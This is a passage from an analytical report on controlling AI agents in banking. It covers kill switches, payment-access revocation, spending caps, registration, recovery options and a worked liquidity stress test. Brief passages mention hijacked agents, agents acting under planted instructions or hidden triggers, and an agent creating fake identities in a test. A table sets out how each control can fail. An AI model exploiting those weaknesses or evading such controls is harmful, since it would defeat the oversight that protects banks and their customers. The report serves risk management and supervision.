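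Breeden said in June that having a person approve every action an agent takes was unlikely to be practical, and that the industry still had to work out how users can consent securely to several transactions at once. A treasurer who receives 200 requests a day will soon approve them without reading them. It would be more useful to consent once to a type of action, with a maximum amount, a list of recipients and an expiry date. Breeden also wanted rules on who pays when an agent makes a mistake, which would affect how carefully each party sets the limits.

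Denton, who works in the Bank of England's Payments Operations Division, proposed in 2025 that withdrawing an agent's access to payments could work as a kill switch. He was writing on Bank Underground, a blog where staff express personal views. Agents often run across several cloud services and countries, so there may be no single machine to switch off. But Denton argued that an agent can do little on a large scale if it cannot pay for anything. He also argued that payments are a good point of control because they are measurable and pass through relatively few institutions, which can see and block them. Banks already do this to enforce sanctions.

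He suggested five measures: registering wallets that agents control; managing agents' connections to financial services more tightly; restricting the purpose, volume or value of their payments; flagging unusual activity; and preparing powers to deny service in high-risk situations. The rules would apply only to agents, so people would keep their present freedom over their own money. Authorities could relax the rules if the fears proved exaggerated.

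The agents most worth stopping, however, have the least reason to register. A thief's agent can use a stolen login, and the agents that banks found in customers' accounts this autumn were there without the banks' permission. Denton replies that enforcement can be imperfect as long as it is central enough to make evasion a nuisance. He makes a similar point about cryptocurrency, which most agents would still need an exchange to turn into ordinary money. His argument is fairly persuasive for large sums, but less so for harm that requires no money, such as creating fake identities, as an agent did in the AI Security Institute's test.

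| Control | What it achieves | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Separate credentials | A bank can stop one agent and trace its payments | An agent uses its owner's login |
| Consent for each kind of action | An agent that may read balances cannot send money | Owners grant every permission to save time |
| Spending cap | The loss has a known maximum | An agent spreads payments over several accounts |
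| Registration | An authority can find agents that share a faulty model | Criminals don't register, and owners don't update their entries |
| Revocation | The agent cannot send new payments | Payments already in the queue still go out |

Registration would be most useful when agents share a fault. If a supplier discovered that one version of its model was misreading invoices, the authority could find all registered agents that used that version and lower their caps, without having to stop agents built on other models.

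### What American regulators are asking

American bank examiners were already asking in June whether AI tools could reach or infer data beyond their authorised limits, whether firms had kill switches, and who had authority to intervene (The Daily Record, 2026).

Regulators' questions became more pointed in the autumn. Anand and colleagues reported for Reuters on 13 October that three regulators were asking whether banks used Chinese-developed technology and whether they had deployed agents in cyber defence. The Chinese financial site 中财网 reported the same day that the three were the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the FDIC. It said they also asked whether banks could audit an agent's decisions and quickly shut down autonomous systems. The regulators were mainly gathering information and had issued no new binding rules.

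On 4 November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for assessing banks' AI, which it calls "super intelligence" after a recent executive order. The framework's main principle is that controls could become stricter as the consequences of a failure grow, however simple the technology. A basic rules-based agent that can start transactions may therefore be riskier than a complex model that only drafts documents. The framework's definition of resilience includes containing an agent's failure while critical business continues, which is harder than switching the agent off. But the framework does not establish supervisory expectations for banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), so a bank does not break a new rule by lacking a tested fallback.

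Banks' answers may not be reassuring. American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* describes a survey of 230 American bankers by Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance software. When asked where their bank was least prepared, 34% chose kill switches and 38% chose reporting AI failures to regulators. The 72% in the headline is the sum of these figures and overstates the result, because a bank can have a kill switch and still consider it its weakest area. Some of the banks whose respondents chose reporting may also have no switch. Still, a third of the bankers chose the control that regulators are asking about, which is a reason to demand a drill instead of a written answer.

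### When the stopped agent was doing essential work

A manager who suspects an agent has to compare the harm from leaving it on with the harm from turning it off. On a simple view, the bank should stop the agent if

chance that it is faulty × hourly loss if it is > hourly cost of stopping it.

Suppose a hijacked agent would misdirect £150 million an hour, of which the bank expects to recover half, and that stopping the agent would cost the bank £3 million an hour in compensation and overtime. The bank should then stop the agent once the probability of a hijack reaches 4%, rather than wait for proof. If the stop also costs other firms £12 million an hour, the threshold for the system as a whole is 20%. A bank that considers only its own costs could therefore stop its agents too readily, and if twenty banks did so on the same rumour, they could cause the outage they were trying to prevent.

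Stopping an agent is less disruptive if the bank has a good fallback. It could return to the software that the agent replaced, if it still has a licence and someone who remembers how to use it, or switch to an agent built on another model. But *The Risks of Generative AI Agents to Financial Services*, a 2024 brief by Todd Phillips for the Roosevelt Institute, warns that a few companies may come to supply most agents, so that one failure affects a large part of the population and leaves customers with no alternative.

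The bank can also reduce an agent's permissions in steps. For example, it can remove the agent's right to release payments but let it keep preparing them for a person to check. Suppose the agent prepares 4,000 payments over a ten-hour day and the bank has 12 qualified staff who can each check 15 an hour. They will release 1,800, or 45%. If they start with the largest, as staff did in the real attack on a Fedwire service provider, those 1,800 will probably include most of the value. The remaining 2,200 may include payments to small suppliers who need the money more urgently, so the bank should decide the order before an incident. It also has to be sure that the fault isn't in the agent's preparation of payments, because staff working at that pace will miss subtle errors.

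Stopping an agent can do damage if it interrupts a task. An agent that is correcting a payee's details, for example, may have cancelled the old payment but not yet sent the new one. Engineers can reduce this risk by making the agent's software either complete both steps or undo the first, and by keeping the record of unfinished tasks outside the agent's control. If the bank stops an agent that screens payments for fraud, it has to hold all payments or send them unscreened, and an attacker could trigger the kill switch to force that choice.

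### Rebuilding, switching over and borrowing another bank's services

Breeden asked whether regulated firms need stronger ways to recover their core systems, such as rebuilding from "bare metal", keeping a completely separate system ready to take over, or arranging for another institution to provide their basic services. She did not propose these as policy.

Rebuilding from bare metal means wiping the machines, or buying new ones, and reinstalling everything from copies that nobody could have altered. This removes malicious software and any instructions that an agent left in its files, but it is slow. After the NotPetya malware struck the shipping company Maersk in 2017, staff reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 personal computers and 2,500 applications in ten days, which its chairman said would normally take six months. Even ten days would far exceed a tolerance that ends on the day a payment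 is due. Rebuilding doesn't correct the records either, so staff still have to check the payee details before loading them.

A separate fail-over system could take over within hours. To be independent, it needs different software and suppliers as well as a different building, because a copy of the same system may contain the same fault. The euro area's T2 outage in 2025 began when a component failed together with its backup. A standby that copies every change immediately will also copy the false ones, so the bank may want a copy of its records that is several hours behind. If it restored service from that copy, staff would have to re-enter the payments from the missing hours.

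A backup system helps only if someone is willing to switch to it. On 20 October 2014, the Bank of England's settlement system was down for about nine hours. The Bank had a backup run by Swift, the international payment-messaging network, but it repaired the main system instead and settled all the day's payments by staying open late. That was a defensible choice, because moving to a rarely used system carries its own risks. A stress test should therefore not assume that an institution will switch to its backup just because it has one. A bank that runs one ordinary working day's business on its backup each year will have a better idea of how long the switch takes.

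The third option comes from Ukraine, where the National Bank launched Power Banking in late 2022, when Russian attacks on the electricity grid were causing long blackouts. Power Banking is a shared network of bank branches with generators, backup communications and extra cash. Customers whose own branch had no power could use another bank's. Power Banking is strong evidence that competitors can serve one another's customers in an emergency if they prepare together.

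The Ukrainian banks mostly lacked power, but their records were intact. A bank with corrupted records cannot tell another bank how much a customer has. Every bank could store a copy of its account balances each night in a common format, where its own systems and agents cannot change it. Sheltered Harbor, an American industry scheme founded in 2015, works broadly like this. Another bank could then pay the affected customers up to a limit, based on the previous day's balances. If a million customers each withdrew £200 a day, that bank would need £200 million a day. The banks would also need to agree who bears the loss when a customer has already spent the money.

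This would work well for households but poorly for large companies, whose payments are too big for such a limit and depend on tailored systems. Wholesale payments would still need a fail-over or a reduced connection like those Mackinnon and Benjamin suggested after the 2024 cyber test. 中财网 reports that supervisors are pressing banks to build backups fully independent of their main systems, so the second option seems to have the most official support.

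### Proof before reconnection

A bank can believe it has recovered hours or days before anyone else is convinced. On 31 January 2023, ransomware hit ION, a company whose software processes derivatives trades. Forty-two of its clients lost service, and several entered trades by hand. The American futures regulator postponed its weekly report on traders' positions for about three weeks because firms could not supply accurate data. Clients want assurance that the supplier's systems are clean, but if each client inspects them separately, the supplier's best engineers spend the week answering questions. One independent report, covering checks that everyone agreed in advance, would be quicker.

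For a compromised agent, the report should confirm that the bank has issued new credentials, removed the planted instruction from every file the agent could read, and compared its payee details with a source the agent could not change. After an agent misbehaves by itself, the bank has to offer evidence about how it is likely to act, which is harder to obtain. If an agent handles n test payments without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as roughly

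upper limit = 3 ÷ n,

with 95% confidence. After 3,000 clean payments, the rate could still be one in 1,000, or four wrong payments a day for an agent that sends 4,000. To be confident of no more than one a week on average, over five working days, the bank would need 60,000 clean payments. It could replay old ones in a few hours, so the number itself is manageable.

The calculation applies only if the agent acts the same way in the test as in real use. It is not useful for an agent that fails only when it reads a particular hidden instruction, or when reserves fall below £1 billion. The test payments should therefore reproduce the conditions that preceded the original failure, and include variations that the agent's developers did not choose.

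Other banks don't need complete proof before a bank reconnects if they can limit their possible losses. The bank could reconnect with staff releasing every payment, then let the agent pay familiar recipients up to £10 million an hour, and raise the cap each day that the agent's payments match the records. The bank would return to full service more slowly, but critical payments could start on the first afternoon. The bank and the payment system's operator should agree in advance who can raise the cap and what evidence would make them lower it.

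## A worked test with numbers

When a bank caps withdrawals or refuses to pay, it protects itself partly by leaving someone else unpaid. An example with illustrative amounts can show how much the bank gains and who goes unpaid. Banks A and B have new balance sheets here.

### The case

The payment system is open from 08:00 to 18:00. At 10:00 a fault stops Bank A's agents from sending payments, but A can still receive them. At that moment Bank B has £10 billion of reserves, and it wants to keep at least £4 billion for urgent payments. B normally pays A £2 billion an hour and receives the same amount back. Its payments to and from all other banks balance.

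B also holds £40 billion of deposits that customers' AI agents can move without a person's approval. In the severe version, these agents respond to news of A's trouble by withdrawing £4 billion every hour, 10% of the opening balance, and sending it to banks other than A.

B has two safeguards. It can refuse to pay A, and it can cap agents' withdrawals at 2% of the opening balance, or £0.8 billion an hour. Assume for now that both start at 10:00, which is generous to B. The calculation is the survival-time formula with B's floor taken off the reserves:

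hours until B reaches its floor = (reserves − floor) ÷ net outflow per hour.

With the outage alone, B loses £2 billion an hour and can afford to lose £6 billion, so it reaches its floor at 13:00.

The payment figures are plausible for a large British bank. Perlin and Schanz (2011), in *System-wide liquidity risk in the United Kingdom's large-value payment system*, studied the seven largest banks in CHAPS using data from 2007. A typical one paid out £817 million every ten minutes, or about £4.9 billion an hour. When one bank in their simulation stopped sending payments and the others kept paying as usual, there was a substantial chance that at least one of the others would run short of liquidity within the first hour. B lasts three hours, so it is not especially fragile.

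The test's withdrawal rate is higher than any on record. Silicon Valley Bank's customers withdrew about 2.5% of its deposits an hour on 9 March 2023, and Coinspeaker's *SVB Customers Tried to Withdraw All of Bank's Deposits in Final Days* reports that they had scheduled another $100 billion for the next day. The bank had about $175 billion of deposits at the end of 2022, according to a fact sheet from the House Financial Services Committee Democrats (2023), so the scheduled withdrawals came to about 57% of deposits, or 5.7% an hour over ten hours.

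### What the safeguards buy

The table assumes that B keeps paying after its reserves fall below its floor, until they run out. After that, it still exchanges balanced payments with other banks but pays nothing more to A or to withdrawing customers.

| Case | B's net outflow per hour | B reaches its floor | Reserves run out | Unpaid to A by 18:00 | Withdrawals unpaid by 18:00 | Total unpaid by B |
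|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outage alone | £2.0bn | 13:00 | 15:00 | £6.0bn | None | £6.0bn |
| Outage and withdrawals | £6.0bn | 11:00 | 11:40 | £12.7bn | £25.3bn | £38.0bn |
| Cap on withdrawals only | £2.8bn | 12:09 | 13:34 | £8.9bn | £29.1bn | £38.0bn |
| B refuses to pay A, no cap | £4.0bn | 11:30 | 12:30 | £16.0bn | £22.0bn | £38.0bn |
| Both safeguards | £0.8bn | 17:30 | Not before the close | £16.0bn | £25.6bn | £41.6bn |

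With both safeguards, B gets through the day and closes with £3.6 billion. The cap alone delays B reaching its floor by 69 minutes and the refusal alone by 30, but together they delay it by six and a half hours. The formula divides by the outflow, so removing the last few billion pounds of outflow adds far more time than removing the first few.

The last column is less encouraging. Between 10:00 and 18:00, £16 billion of payments to A fall due and customers' agents request £32 billion. B has £10 billion to meet these demands of £48 billion, so at least £38 billion must go unpaid whatever it does. The safeguards cannot reduce that amount, but they change who goes unpaid and when. Using both raises the unpaid total to £41.6 billion, because B keeps £3.6 billion for itself.

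The total can fall only if B borrows, A recovers, or depositors calm down. The safeguards allow time for those things to happen. Without the safeguards, B has 100 minutes to arrange a loan before its reserves run out, and a central bank that has never valued B's collateral would probably need longer.

### Whether B's survival counts as a pass

The result might satisfy B's supervisor, but it might not satisfy an authority that judges the whole system by whether critical payments settle on the day they are due. At 18:00 B has still not sent A £16 billion, and A has not sent B the same amount.

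B could not easily claim the Financial Policy Committee's exception for a bank that has to wait for another organisation to recover, because A could receive payments throughout and B was able to pay but chose not to. B could argue more strongly that paying would have done more harm, since its reserves would have run out at 13:34 with only the cap in place.

Other banks would probably have made the same choice. *Banks' intraday liquidity management during operational outages* (Merrouche and Schanz, 2009) examines how CHAPS banks treat a bank that can receive payments but not send them. According to Perlin and Schanz, the other banks reduce their payments to it to save liquidity.

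The £16 billion would be easy to settle if A's staff restarted its payments before the close. At 17:00, for example, A and B would owe each other £14 billion, and a payment system that matches offsetting payments could settle both sides with almost no reserves. The length of A's outage therefore matters more for the pass mark than either of B's safeguards.

B could also hold back only the payments to A that can wait. Breeden and Mackinnon mention an industry framework for deciding which sterling payments are critical. If a tenth of the payments to A were critical, B would send A £0.2 billion an hour. B would then reach its floor at 16:00 and, without borrowing, close with £2 billion. It would need to borrow £2 billion to stay at its floor. That seems worthwhile for the system, since the loan would let £1.6 billion of critical payments go through.

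The £25.6 billion of refused withdrawals is harder to judge. Much of it is money customers only wanted to move somewhere safer, and they lose little by waiting if B is sound. But a company that needs 30% of its balance for wages could withdraw only 16% by the close. B must also decide how to divide the £0.8 billion an hour among customers. If it serves requests in order of arrival, the fastest agents get everything and the others learn to be faster next time. B can remove the advantage of speed by limiting each customer to 2% of their balance an hour.

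B would open the next morning with £3.6 billion of reserves and £25.6 billion of withdrawals that customers still wanted. To pay them all and keep its reserves at the floor, it would need to raise £26 billion overnight. A's recovery would not help, because the two banks owe each other the same amount.

### Changing one assumption at a time

Mackinnon and Benjamin's letter came with a list of factors that make a scenario more severe, including its duration, timing and scale. Each row below changes one assumption in the case with withdrawals.

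| Change | Floor reached, no safeguards | Floor reached, both safeguards | B's reserves at 18:00, both safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11:00 | 17:30 | £3.6bn |
| Agents try to withdraw 2.5% an hour | 12:00 | 17:30 | £3.6bn |
| Agents try to withdraw 20% an hour | 10:36 | 17:30 | £3.6bn |
| Agents control £4bn of deposits | 12:30 | Not reached | £9.4bn |
| Safeguards start 10 minutes late | 11:00 | 16:25 | £2.7bn |
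| Safeguards start 30 minutes late | 11:00 | 14:15 | £1.0bn |
| Safeguards start an hour late | 11:00 | 11:00 | None; gone at 16:00 |
| A second bank stops sending | 10:45 | 17:30 | £3.6bn |
| Customers approve a quarter of the blocked withdrawals by hand | 11:00 | 13:45 | None; gone at 16:15 |
| Other banks send B £0.5bn an hour less | 10:55 | 14:37 | None; gone at 17:42 |
| The cap stops working at noon | 11:00 | 13:06 | None; gone at 14:06 |

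The withdrawal rate matters a great deal when there are no safeguards, but safeguards make it almost irrelevant as long as agents ask for more than the cap allows. A tester can therefore draw useful conclusions about a bank with a working cap without knowing whether agents would withdraw 5% or 50% an hour. If agents controlled only £4 billion, their withdrawals would bring B to its floor just half an hour sooner than the outage alone. The £4 billion figure is probably closer to the position today, given the technical hurdles and inertia that Crosman reported.

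Delay is much more damaging. B loses £100 million a minute until the safeguards start, and for each minute of delay, B reaches the floor six and a half minutes sooner. If the safeguards start more than about 41 minutes late, B runs out of reserves before the close.

*A liquidity black hole* (Heijmans and van der Woerd, 2025) offers some evidence on how soon B could know about A. It uses 2022 data from TARGET2, then the euro area's system for large payments, to work out the longest that each bank usually goes without sending a payment at a given time of day. A longer gap sets off an alert. For large banks the alert comes within ten minutes, whereas TARGET2 required them to report an outage only after 30 minutes. That difference is worth two hours and ten minutes to B. The method would miss an agent that keeps sending payments to the wrong accounts, because the payments would not stop.

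They also found that an outage in the morning is far more dangerous than one late in the day, when a bank has already made most of its important payments. This holds for B if there are no withdrawals, because an outage that began at 15:00 would bring B to its floor only as the system closed. With withdrawals and no safeguards, B would still reach its floor within an hour of a 15:00 outage.

Even ten minutes may be too slow for the cap. *AgentBank* (Xiang, Perešíni and colleagues, 2026) simulated a run on a bank that serves AI agents on a blockchain. Automated depositors claimed its entire reserve within 27 seconds of a loss becoming public, while human owners took 2.6 hours. These times depend heavily on the assumed reaction times, which had a median of one minute for agents and six hours for people. The simulation is therefore better evidence that a person would be too slow to step in than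 of how fast real agents would act. Agents at B would need to move only 15% of their deposits to bring it to its floor.

This is a good argument for a cap that is always on. If the refusal to pay A is the only thing that starts 30 minutes late, B reaches its floor at 16:15 instead of 14:15 and closes with £2.6 billion.

Suppose next that a second bank, C, runs the same payment agents as A and stops at the same moment, and that B also exchanges £2 billion an hour with C. If B refuses to pay either bank, its reserves last as long as before, but it leaves £32 billion of payments unsettled instead of £16 billion. If B notices only A's outage and keeps paying C, it reaches its floor at 12:09. The likelihood of a joint outage depends on r, the correlation between failures of the two banks' agents. If each bank's agents have a 1% chance of failing on a given day, the chance that C's fail on a day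 when A's do is 1% if the failures are independent, 11% if r is 0.1 and about 50% if r is 0.5.

The last three rows of the table test assumptions in the main case. A cap on agents still lets customers approve transfers themselves, and frightened treasurers would probably do so. Other banks might also reduce their payments to B, as the largest American banks did to weaker ones in March 2023. If the cap fails at noon, agents may resend all the requests B has refused since 10:00. These total £6.4 billion, which would take B from £8.4 billion to £2 billion almost at once, so the 13:06 in the table is optimistic.

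### Running the case in reverse

For a reverse stress test, suppose that B fails if it falls below its floor before 18:00 although both safeguards are working from 10:00. The smallest withdrawal rate that could cause this is just above

(reserves − floor) ÷ (deposits agents can move × hours left) = 6 ÷ (40 × 8) = 1.875% an hour.

B's cap of 2% is slightly too high to protect its own floor. A cap of 1.8% would be enough, as would another £0.4 billion of reserves. Breaching the floor would not take an unprecedented run, because Silicon Valley Bank's customers withdrew faster than 1.875% an hour. If B were 30 minutes late in refusing to pay A, the rate needed to breach the floor would fall to about 1.6%.

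A tester can also hold the cap at 2% and find the smallest amount of deposits under agents' control that would breach the floor. That amount is just over £37.5 billion, only 6% below the assumed £40 billion. Banks cannot yet reliably recognise customers' agents, so no one could measure the deposits under agents' control to within 6%, and it would be a mistake to report that B had passed or failed on its floor. The evidence that B would not run out of reserves is stronger, because running out would take withdrawals of 3.125% an hour, well above the cap.

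The system can fail its test much more easily. If A's agents fail at 17:00 and stay down until the close, £2 billion of A's payments to B will not settle, even if nobody withdraws money and B has plenty of reserves. A test designed to find the smallest run that could hurt B would not detect this failure.

### A checklist for judging a test

These questions apply to any test of this kind, whether a bank or an authority ran it.

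- Does the result include the payments that nobody made? B's £3.6 billion at the close means little without the £41.6 billion that B left unpaid.
- Do the amounts add up? The money due should equal the money paid plus the money still owed. If a safeguard seems to make an obligation disappear, there is probably a mistake in the model.
- When does each safeguard start, and who or what starts it? The answer should come from a drill. An assumed start at 10:00 made B look much safer than a start at 10:30.
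- Which numbers did somebody measure? In B's case the amount that agents control is a guess, and the conclusion about its floor depends on it.
- How small a change would reverse the conclusion? If it is smaller than the likely error in the data, the tester should report a range.
- Does at least one version assume that a safeguard fails? Mackinnon and Benjamin advise that a test may need to assume this, for instance that the first backup is unavailable.
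- Do other banks and customers react? B's balanced payments with everyone else were convenient for the arithmetic, but a real crisis could upset them by lunchtime.
- Did the tester try a different fault? If A's agents were sending money to the wrong accounts, B's refusal to pay would drain A's reserves faster.
- Does the test cover the next morning? A queue of refused withdrawals is still there when the cap comes off.
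- What will somebody do differently? B could lower its cap to 1.8%, keep it on permanently, and arrange in advance to borrow against its bonds. If a test leads to no decision of this kind, it was probably too vague or too easy.
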